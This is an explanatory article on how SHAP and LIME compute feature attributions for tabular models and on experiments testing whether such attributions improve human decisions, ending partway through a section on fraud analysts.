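# SHAP and LIME feature attributions in decisions based on tabular predictions

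## The decision tasks, the conditions compared and the measures used

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both work on tabular data, in which each case is a row of named features, such as an applicant's income, a defendant's age or a patient's blood pressure. They assign each feature a signed number, called a feature attribution, showing how much it moved the prediction up or down. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) calculates these numbers with a game-theoretic rule for dividing a total among contributors. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) takes them from a simple linear model fitted to the original model's predictions near that case.

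In many settings where tabular models are used, a person such as a fraud analyst, judge, loan officer or doctor sees the prediction and then makes the decision. Attributions are meant to help this person notice when the model is wrong and follow it when it is right. Researchers have tested whether they do in experiments on fraud, recidivism, income, house prices, loans and clinical risk. How to interpret the results depends a good deal on what the participants saw and what the researchers measured.

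### One case, three screens

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online merchant whose fraud model scores every order from 0 to 1000. The merchant's system approves orders that score under 500 and declines those above 617. Most of the orders that human analysts review score between these thresholds.

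In the data-only condition, the analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account, but nothing from the model. The analyst can approve the order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague, who will probably get it right but take much longer. In the model-only condition, despite its name, the analyst sees the same data plus the model's score, 570. The attribution condition adds a panel below the transaction details. It might show that a shipping address far from the card's billing address raised the score by 60 points and that a four-year-old account lowered it by 35.

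*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment at the same merchant with these three stages. The set-up works for other decisions with little change. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), participants read a short description of a defendant and judged whether that person would reoffend, with no help, with a prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The explanation was an "anchor", an if-then rule sufficient to determine the prediction, rather than a score per feature, so the results are evidence about explanations in general more than about SHAP or LIME.

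Only one of the possible comparisons isolates what the explanation adds. The difference between the attribution condition and the data-only condition has two parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{attribution}} - A_{\text{data}}}_{\text{whole package}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{data}})}_{\text{the prediction}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{attribution}} - A_{\text{model}})}_{\text{the explanation}}$$

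where *A* is accuracy, or any other measure of the decisions. A study without a model-only group observes the left-hand side and cannot split it. Alufaisan and colleagues ran into a clear case of this when participants judged people's incomes. Those who saw a prediction with an explanation beat those who saw neither, comfortably so (p < 0.001). But those who saw the bare prediction beat the unaided group as well, and the two aided groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Without the prediction-only group, Alufaisan and colleagues note, it would have been reasonable, and wrong, to credit the explanation. An early and much-cited test of SHAP had exactly this gap. Five anesthesiologists looked for the risk of low blood oxygen in recorded surgeries, either from their own knowledge or with the model and its SHAP explanations together. Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that the system as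 a whole helped, and conclude that the study gives no evidence about the explanations.

The data-only condition also matters because a score can make people's decisions worse, by drawing them away from good judgments they would have made on their own. An attribution panel that undoes only part of this harm will look like a success when compared with the score alone.

Researchers can also make the comparison within one person by revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people answer visual logic puzzles, then showed them an AI's answer, then its explanation, with a chance to revise each time. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Self-rated confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 at the same stages.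 So the prediction raised accuracy and the explanation raised confidence. The explanations were heatmaps or written rationales for puzzles, a task very different from judging tabular predictions. The design is not biased against explanations in general, since a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues on law-school admission questions, which did have a prediction-only group, found 72.5% accuracy with explanations written by a language model and 48.5% with the answer alone.

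### COMPAS, Adult and the people who judge them

Two public datasets turn up again and again, mostly because the true outcome is on record and an ordinary person can understand the question.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool that gives criminal defendants a risk score. The dataset of the same name became well known in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica used it to examine the tool for racial bias. The version that Alufaisan and colleagues used has 6,479 rows, with gender, age, race, number of prior offences, degree of the charge, the COMPAS risk score, and whether the person reoffended within two years, which is the outcome to be predicted. Researchers usually train their own model on these rows, so "the model" in a COMPAS experiment is seldom the COMPAS tool itself. Reoffending is hard to predict for both models and people. Alufaisan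 and colleagues' best model reached 68% accuracy and their unaided participants reached 63.7%, which leaves a fairly small gap for any assistance to close.

Adult, also called Census income, comes from 1994 census data. Each of its 32,561 rows describes a person by twelve features, such as age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours and capital gains. The task is to predict whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants the threshold was 88,000 dollars, to allow for inflation. Their model reached 82% accuracy. They also rebalanced the data so that half the people had high incomes. This common step makes the expected score for guessing 50%, but it also makes the task less realistic.

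Most participants in these experiments are laypeople recruited online. Alufaisan and colleagues paid 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk four dollars each, and the median worker completed ten practice and fifty test cases in 18 minutes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should have. Twenty of them used lay participants, with an average of about 309 people per study, and in 45% the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise.

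Professionals can check the model against more knowledge than such participants can. A fraud analyst has seen many orders and knows which odd combinations are innocent, whereas someone recruited online to judge a defendant has only the six facts on the screen and a hunch. An attribution may help the analyst see how the model went wrong, while the lay reader can do little with one such as "three prior offences: raises risk". Lay readers might, however, have more to learn from attributions. The practical problem with studying professionals is the small number of participants. Jesus and colleagues had three analysts, each making many decisions, which gives a lot of evidence about those three people but less about analysts in general.

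### Measuring the decision

For a yes-or-no outcome, call fraud (or reoffending, or high income) the positive class. Every decision is then a true positive (TP), a true negative (TN), a false positive (FP) or a false negative (FN), and

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of actual frauds that the analyst stops. The false positive rate is the share of honest orders that the analyst blocks. Accuracy alone can mislead because only about 15% of the orders that reach the merchant's analysts are fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time and stop no fraud. Jesus and colleagues prefer these three measures to precision (the share of blocked orders that really were fraud) because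 their denominators depend only on the sample, not on how many orders the analyst blocks, so researchers can work out beforehand how many cases they need. None of the three accounts for the cost of an error, so Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced accuracy with a measure of revenue lost, which weighs each mistake by its dollar value.

### Measuring reliance on the model

Another family of measures compares the person's decision with the model's prediction. Agreement is the share of all cases in which the two match. Overreliance is the share of the model's wrong predictions that the person follows, and underreliance the share of its right predictions that the person rejects:

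$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions followed}}{\text{wrong predictions}}, \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right predictions rejected}}{\text{right predictions}}.$$

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) define the two errors in the same way in *"Are You Really Sure?"*. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) call the combined measure appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. They point out that this measure is the same as accuracy.

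Agreement with a model is, by itself, a poor measure of decision accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a model that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong predictions and 33.3% if they override only the right ones, even though the rate of agreement is the same.

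A person can agree with the model without being influenced by it. Someone who would have approved the camera order anyway, and approves it after seeing an incorrect low score, counts as overreliant under the definition above even though the model changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that if a person's first decision already matched the advice, nobody can infer reliance from the final one. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting a decision before showing the prediction and looking only at disagreements. From these cases they can calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were first wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their decision when they were first right and the model was wrong.

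Raees and Papangelis found the field about evenly split, with ten studies using the older definitions, ten using this newer approach and two using a third scheme that classes the technology's influence as beneficial or harmful. Studies can also use the same term for different calculations. The formulas for over- and underreliance in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divide by the number of initial disagreements rather than the number of wrong or right predictions, so 30% in one paper may not be comparable with 30% in another. The two-step procedure, which twenty of their 22 studies used, also has a drawback. Having to commit to an answer first makes people think, and earlier work on human-AI teams found that people decided best under that arrangement, but an analyst at a merchant normally sees the score straight away.

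When the answer is a number, such as a house price, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}.$$

If a person first says 300,000, the model says 400,000 and the person settles on 350,000, the weight is 50,000/100,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it entirely. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis swaps the numerator and denominator of this fraction.) Like agreement, the weight doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

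One more source of confusion is the word "agreement" itself, which some papers use for agreement among people. Jesus and colleagues gave their analysts a shared set of transactions and computed Fleiss' kappa, which is

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e},$$

with $\bar{P}$ the average share of pairs of reviewers who decide a case alike and $\bar{P}_e$ the share to expect by chance. This is consensus among reviewers, and it can come apart from agreement with the model completely. Three analysts who all approve an order that the model would block have perfect consensus and no agreement. Consensus may also rise for a dull reason: if everyone leans harder on the same score, everyone's decisions become more alike, including the wrong ones.

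### Discrimination, and why accuracy can rise without it

What attributions are supposed to improve is discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. Here the word needs an object. An analyst can discriminate between fraud and honest orders, which the true and false positive rates capture, or between the model's right and wrong predictions. For the latter, let *H* be the share of right predictions the person follows and *F* the share of wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, combines them into two numbers:

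$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.84. A d' of zero means that the person follows right and wrong predictions equally often. The criterion *c* measures the person's general inclination to accept predictions, and is negative for someone who tends to accept them and positive for someone who tends to reject them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for using d' and *c* on the ground that accuracy and agreement cannot show whether an interface has changed how much evidence people require.

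In an invented example, a model is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without attributions, people follow 80% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. With attributions, they follow 90% of the right ones and about 75.6% of the wrong ones. These percentages are chosen so that d' is the same in both conditions.

| | Without attributions | With attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
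| Wrong predictions followed (of 30) | 18 | 22.7 |
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy | 68% | 70.3% |
| d' | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| c | −0.55 | −0.99 |

Accuracy is the 56 right predictions followed plus the 12 wrong ones rejected, 68 in all. Afterwards it is 63 plus 7.3, or 70.3. An experimenter could report this as a modest improvement, even though people are no better at spotting the model's errors. They have only become more willing to follow the model, which adds seven correct decisions and removes nearly five. Following the model in every case would have scored 70%.

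Now let the model be right on only 50 of the 100 cases and keep everything else the same. Accuracy starts at 40 + 20 = 60% and ends at 45 + 12.2, or about 57%. The identical change in behaviour now does harm. In general, with *p* the model's own accuracy,

$$\text{accuracy} = pH + (1-p)(1-F), \qquad \text{agreement} = pH + (1-p)F,$$

and for this particular shift the break-even point is a model that is right about 61% of the time. So accuracy can rise through agreement alone, provided that the model is good enough. Real improvement would look different. If attributions moved people to 85% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy would climb to 74.5% while agreement barely changed, from 74% to 74.5%, and d' would go from 0.59 to about 1.04.

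*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) derives the same dependence on the model's accuracy and applies d' and *c* to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, including some on rearrest predictions. When person and AI initially disagreed, people took the AI's advice 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own view 80% of the time if it was wrong. That corresponds to a d' of about 0.4 and a clearly positive *c*, which reflects a tendency to stick with their own view. These rates cover only initial disagreements, whereas the worked example counts every case. Over all cases, a person who never looked at the prediction would still "follow" right predictions more often than wrong ones if they were decent at the task. A d' computed over all cases therefore mixes skill at the task with skill at judging the model, and its absolute level means little. Comparing two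 groups who judge similar cases, one with attributions and one without, is more informative.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the payoff people lose into two parts. It compares three payoffs: what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing optimally between the person's own answer and the AI's (*R*), what that decision-maker would earn if forced to side with the AI exactly as often as real people did (*R*ᵐ), and what people actually earned (*B*). The gap *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall. The gap *R*ᵐ − *B* is the discrimination loss, which comes from relying on the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions in which the original researchers had blamed overreliance. They found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often,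 but that very little of the loss came from this and nearly all of it was discrimination loss.

### Trust ratings and guessing the model's output

Many evaluations of explanations do not measure how well people make decisions. In some, participants report how much they trust the model or how helpful they found the explanation. In others, they do a proxy task, usually predicting the model's output from the case and the explanation. Both methods are inexpensive, and it seems plausible that their results would track the quality of decisions.

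Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, checked. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. It explained itself either with similar example meals or with a list of ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, with 183 participants, 58% said they trusted the version with examples more. When 102 other people had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's help, the preference flipped, and 65% of those who saw explanations put more trust in the ingredient lists. Yet on the cases where the AI was wrong, participants were right 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. They trusted more the version that left them worse at catching errors. (Explanations of either kind did raise overall accuracy in this experiment, from 68% to 74%,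 so the finding is about what to measure and not a verdict against explaining.)

The proxy task probably misleads because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but may hardly glance at it when their task is to judge the meal. In a small follow-up consistent with this explanation, Buçinca and colleagues had eleven people do the real task while thinking aloud, which forced them to dwell on the explanations. Eight of them preferred the examples, as participants in the proxy task had.

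## How SHAP and LIME turn a prediction into feature attributions

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of reoffending for the average defendant and 80% for a young defendant with many prior convictions. To attribute the 80% prediction to features such as age and prior convictions, SHAP and LIME both run the model on altered versions of the case. They differ in which alterations they make and how they combine the results.

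### Shapley values by hand

The rule that SHAP uses comes from Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 for players who earn something together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictions, as others had done with earlier methods. The features are the players and the prediction is what they earn. The attribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

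*F* is the set of all *d* features. *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The value function *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*, so the square bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* is added. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* if the features become known one at a time in random order.

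For the young defendant with many priors, let *v*(none) = 0.40, *v*(young) = 0.50, *v*(many priors) = 0.60 and *v*(both) = 0.80. Two features can be added in only two orders, each with weight ½.

| Order | Young adds | Many priors adds |
|---|---|---|
| Young first | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Many priors first | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Average (the attribution) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

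The attributions sum to 0.40, which is the gap between the baseline of 0.40 and the prediction of 0.80.

Youth adds 0.10 on its own but 0.20 in someone with many priors, so 0.10 of the total comes from the combination. The Shapley rule splits that 0.10 equally between the two features. The resulting attributions don't show that the features interact, because a model with *v*(young) = 0.55 and *v*(many priors) = 0.65, in which the two effects add up, would produce exactly the same attributions.

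Lundberg and Lee justify the averaging by showing that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline plus the attributions equals the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's attribution doesn't fall.

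### What it means not to know a feature

The uniqueness result holds once someone has chosen *v*. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that it does nothing to settle that choice. Most models need a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in the ones it is treating as unknown. Three common ways of doing so are:

- a fixed baseline, which takes the missing values from one reference case;
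- the marginal (or interventional) version, which draws them from the dataset at large and ignores the features already known;
- the conditional (or observational) version, which draws them from cases that share the known features.

A hypothetical model shows how much this matters. It ignores age and outputs 0.80 for anyone with many priors and 0.30 for everyone else. Half of all defendants are young, and 60% of young defendants and 20% of older ones have many priors. The defendant is again young and has many priors.

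| Version | v(none) | v(young) | v(many priors) | v(both) | Attribution: young | Attribution: many priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (older, few priors) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

In the conditional version, youth gets credit even though the model doesn't use it, because young defendants more often have many priors. The same happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on four features, excluding body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index still received a conditional attribution because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Sundararajan and Najmi consider such results a defect, because an auditor could wrongly conclude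 that a model uses a forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues suggest that these attributions could help reveal when permitted features are standing in for a forbidden one.

Chen and colleagues say the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". Conditional values help a biologist looking for genes that matter, because they spread credit over correlated genes. Marginal values better suit a reviewer who wants to know why the model flagged a particular order or defendant, because that is a question about the model. However, computing marginal values can involve querying the model about impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Conditional values are hard to compute because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values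 Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to estimate it with models pretrained for tabular data.

There is still no agreement on which version of SHAP to use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation, but then assume independent features to make it easier to estimate, which yields the marginal version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy and classifies several earlier papers the opposite way from Chen and colleagues. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compare eight versions, none of which reliably made reviewers more accurate. The word "SHAP" in the description of an experiment therefore doesn't fully determine which numbers the participants saw.

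### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter

With *d* features there are 2^*d* groups to evaluate. The fraud model that Jesus and colleagues studied has 111 features, or about 2.6 × 10³³ groups, so nobody applies the formula directly to a model of that size.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model. It evaluates *v* on a sample of groups and fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature, giving each group the weight

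$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the groups of that size. Very small and very large groups get the most weight. With these weights, the regression coefficients are the Shapley values. KernelSHAP samples the groups, so its results contain some noise.

TreeSHAP avoids the noise for models made of decision trees, which are very common for tabular data. The algorithm, introduced by Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, follows all groups of features down a tree at once. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. They report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. A later version, described in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion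 and colleagues, 2019), also has an option that treats the features as independent, so the problem of how to treat absent features remains even when the calculation is exact.

Saabas's TreeInterpreter, an older method for trees, follows a case from the root to its leaf and credits each change in the expected output to the feature used at that split. This amounts to using a single order of features instead of averaging over all orders as SHAP does. In the example with *v*(both) = 0.80, a tree that splits on age first would give youth 0.10 and priors 0.30, while a tree that splits on priors first would give each 0.20.

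TreeInterpreter is inconsistent because its attribution to a feature can fall when the model relies on that feature more. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a tree outputs a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. They then add 10 points for anyone with a cough, and the new tree splits on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, TreeInterpreter's attribution to cough falls from 40 to 25, while the Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. The two methods' attributions become more similar with many trees that split in different orders, so the difference may be smaller in a large forest.

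### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define LIME's explanation of case *x* as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here *f* is the original model and *g* is a candidate from *G*, the set of simple models, usually linear. Each *z* is an altered copy of the case *x*, and *z'* is the same copy simplified to ones and zeros. The weight π*ₓ*(*z*) is larger for copies closer to *x*, so the loss *L* measures how poorly *g* approximates *f* near *x*. The term Ω(*g*) penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any *g* that uses more than a set number of features.

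Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the standard software does with a table row whose features are numbers:

1. It cuts every feature into four ranges, using the quartiles of the training data. A defendant's five priors might become "more than three priors".
2. It makes thousands of altered rows. For each feature it picks one of the four ranges at random and draws a value from it. It then records a one if the range is the defendant's own and a zero if not.
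3. It asks the model for a prediction on every altered row.
4. It weights the rows by closeness, which here depends on how many features stayed in the defendant's range.
5. It fits a weighted linear model to the predictions, usually keeping only a few features, and reports the coefficients as attributions.

A coefficient of 0.2 for "more than three priors" means that, among the altered rows, the output is about 0.2 higher for rows in that range than for rows outside it, holding the other features' ranges fixed. Because step 2 draws each feature separately, LIME, like marginal SHAP, queries the model about people with impossible combinations of features. A case can change within its ranges without affecting the explanation, but a small change that crosses a boundary can produce a completely different one.

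LIME's result also depends on how it weights rows by their closeness to the case being explained. Suppose the model's outputs for the four kinds of defendant are 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, and LIME samples each kind equally often. If all rows have the same weight, the coefficients are 0.15 for youth and 0.25 for priors, the same as the Shapley values. If each mismatch with the case cuts a row's weight to a quarter, the coefficients become 0.18 and 0.28, which sum to 0.46 and no longer match the gap of 0.40. Lundberg and Lee raise this kind of objection to LIME. They argue that its users choose the weights by rule of thumb, and that the attributions then lose local accuracy or consistency.

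In practice, LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction. Each run draws new altered rows, which can lead to a different linear model and so to a different explanation (*Statistical stability indices for LIME*, 2020). Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tested this in *S-LIME* by explaining one prediction from a breast cancer dataset 100 times, with 1,000 altered rows and the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. When two features are about equally useful, a slightly different sample can decide which of them makes the list.

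Sampling more rows makes the choice of features more stable. Each time Zhou and colleagues' method selects a feature, it tests whether a new sample would probably lead to the same choice, and draws more rows if it might not. Jesus and colleagues used 5,000 rows and a fixed random seed in their fraud experiment. A fixed seed makes the explanation repeatable, but the features near the bottom of the list may still be there by chance.

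### Anchors, bars and colours

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin later developed anchors, the if-then rules that Alufaisan and colleagues showed their participants. An anchor might be "if the defendant is under 25 and has more than three priors, the model predicts reoffending". When those conditions are met, the prediction will nearly always stay the same even if the other features vary. The rule leaves out any evidence against the prediction, which an attribution panel does show, though the panel doesn't guarantee that the prediction holds for similar cases.

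Reviewers usually see attributions as a short bar chart. Jesus and colleagues showed fraud analysts the six features with the largest scores, described in plain language and colored red if they raised the risk or green if they lowered it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed four bars, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high", beside the risk score and its percentile. Because these charts show so few features, the visible bars may not add up to a meaningful total, even when the full set of Shapley values does.

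Colour conventions vary between displays. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a patient with suspected flu, green marks symptoms that support the prediction, such as sneezing, and red marks evidence against it. A feature that supported a prediction of fraud would be red on the analysts' screen.

The methods also show different features. Across the transactions in the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the top six features in LIME's explanations came from only 34 of the 111 available, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. One feature appeared in 89.7% of the LIME explanations, so an analyst may well stop reading it.

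### What an attribution leaves open

An attribution describes the model, which can be wrong about the world. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, probably because asthma patients received treatment sooner. A faithful attribution would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor who took this for a causal effect might delay care for the patients who need it most. The same attribution could help a doctor catch the error, but only if the doctor already had the medical knowledge to recognize it.

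Attributions also don't show whether the prediction is right. Despite its name, local accuracy means only that the attributions match the model's output. The young defendant's attributions are 0.15 and 0.25 whether or not he reoffends.

A positive bar also doesn't necessarily mean that a higher value of the feature would raise the score, though people tend to read it that way. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. If a loan model predicts a lower risk of default for higher incomes, an applicant with a low income has a positive bar for income, even though a higher income would reduce the risk. Someone who knows that the model is linear and that the income is below average can still work out the direction. In a nonlinear model, knowing whether the value is above or below average isn't enough. Suppose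 risk depends only on the number of priors and is 0.2 for most people, 0.7 for people with three priors and 0.6 for people with four. The bar for someone with three priors is large and positive, yet a fourth would lower the score.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) extended this point to all methods that share two properties with SHAP. The attributions add up to the gap from the baseline, and in a model without interactions each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, such attributions aren't guaranteed to predict better than random guessing whether raising a feature would raise the output. Nor does a score of zero show that the output is insensitive to the feature. The theorem concerns rules that must work for every model in the class, so it doesn't imply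 that a particular attribution is misleading. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, some of them tabular. They recommend changing the input and running the model again, which is close to what counterfactual explanations do.

This theorem does not apply to LIME because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the gap. LIME's linear fit may not hold for changes far beyond the neighbourhood.

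Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all the models that would make the same prediction for the case, then keep those that would also have the same explanation. If the remaining set is no less complex, in a technical sense from learning theory, they call the explanation uninformative. SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar cases. That seems too strong for a fraud analyst deciding one order, who may only need to see that the model is reacting to an address the customer has used for years. But the result does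 mean that the analyst shouldn't expect one order's explanation to show how a complicated model will treat the next order.

### What the inventors claimed

Ribeiro and colleagues offered LIME as a solution to the problem of "trusting a prediction", by which they meant relying on it enough to act. They wrote that a doctor who has an intelligible explanation "is much better positioned to make a decision" with a model's help. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, wrote that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust".

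Ribeiro and colleagues tested trust in single predictions with simulated users. They labelled a quarter of the features untrustworthy, and the simulated user rejected a prediction if, according to the explanation, removing those features would have flipped it. LIME did better than three alternatives, but these users knew in advance which features to distrust, and working that out is the hard part for a real reviewer.

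Their experiments with people concerned whole models for text and images. In one, 27 graduate students looked at a classifier that the researchers had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Ten students trusted it before seeing explanations and three afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that explanations can expose a crude flaw to people who know what such flaws look like. A fraud model in daily use presumably no longer has its crudest flaws, and its mistakes on single orders are harder to see.

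Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide a sickness score between two symptoms and 52 people to divide a prize among three men. The answers were closer to SHAP than to the rival methods. Lundberg, Erion and Lee ran a similar study with 34 people and the fever-and-cough tree, and the most popular answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. These studies suggest that people find the Shapley rule a natural way to share credit. However, the participants already knew how the score or prize came about, and none had to judge whether a prediction was correct.

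## Professional fraud analysts reviewing flagged transactions

A fraud analyst's decisions later turn out to be right or wrong, unlike those of someone dividing up a sickness score or a prize. Three analysts who review orders for the large online merchant described earlier took part in two experiments with SHAP and LIME. In the first, seeing the model's score seemed to make them less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score helped, and the explanations mostly slowed the analysts down.

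### The orders the model can't settle

The merchant's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, it automatically approves 82.1% of orders and declines 3.2%. Analysts review the orders in between, which score from 500 to 617, plus a few outside that range that the merchant's own rules flag.

This leaves the analysts with the hardest cases, because the model has already dealt with the obvious frauds and the obviously honest customers. The score is also less informative for these orders than for a random order, because every order in the band lies within the same 117 points of a 1000-point scale. A score of 570 mostly means that the order is in the band. To do better than the model, an analyst needs information the model doesn't have, for instance that an unfamiliar shipping address is a hotel.

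Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that explanations could be less clear-cut for middling scores than for very high or very low ones, which may make attributions less useful here too. If so, the results may not carry over to work such as outreach to high-risk patients, where staff start from the top of a ranked list.

The model scores orders within the band but does not classify them, so analysts have no right or wrong prediction to follow or reject. Overreliance and underreliance, as defined earlier, therefore have no clear meaning here. The two experiments measured how well analysts distinguished fraudulent orders from legitimate ones.

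### The first experiment, with half the orders fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues had the analysts review 200 orders with only the data, then 200 with the score as well, then 300 with each of three explainers (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter). The analysts could only approve or decline. All the orders came from the review band, but the researchers chose them so that half were fraudulent.

| Condition | Accuracy | Frauds caught (recall) | Honest orders blocked | Seconds per order | Consensus (κ) |
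|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Model-only | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

The analysts were most accurate without any help. Seeing the model's score made them about 25% faster, but their accuracy was no better than chance. Jesus and colleagues count the drop in accuracy as significant (p = 0.08) because they set their threshold at 0.10, but it would not be significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05.

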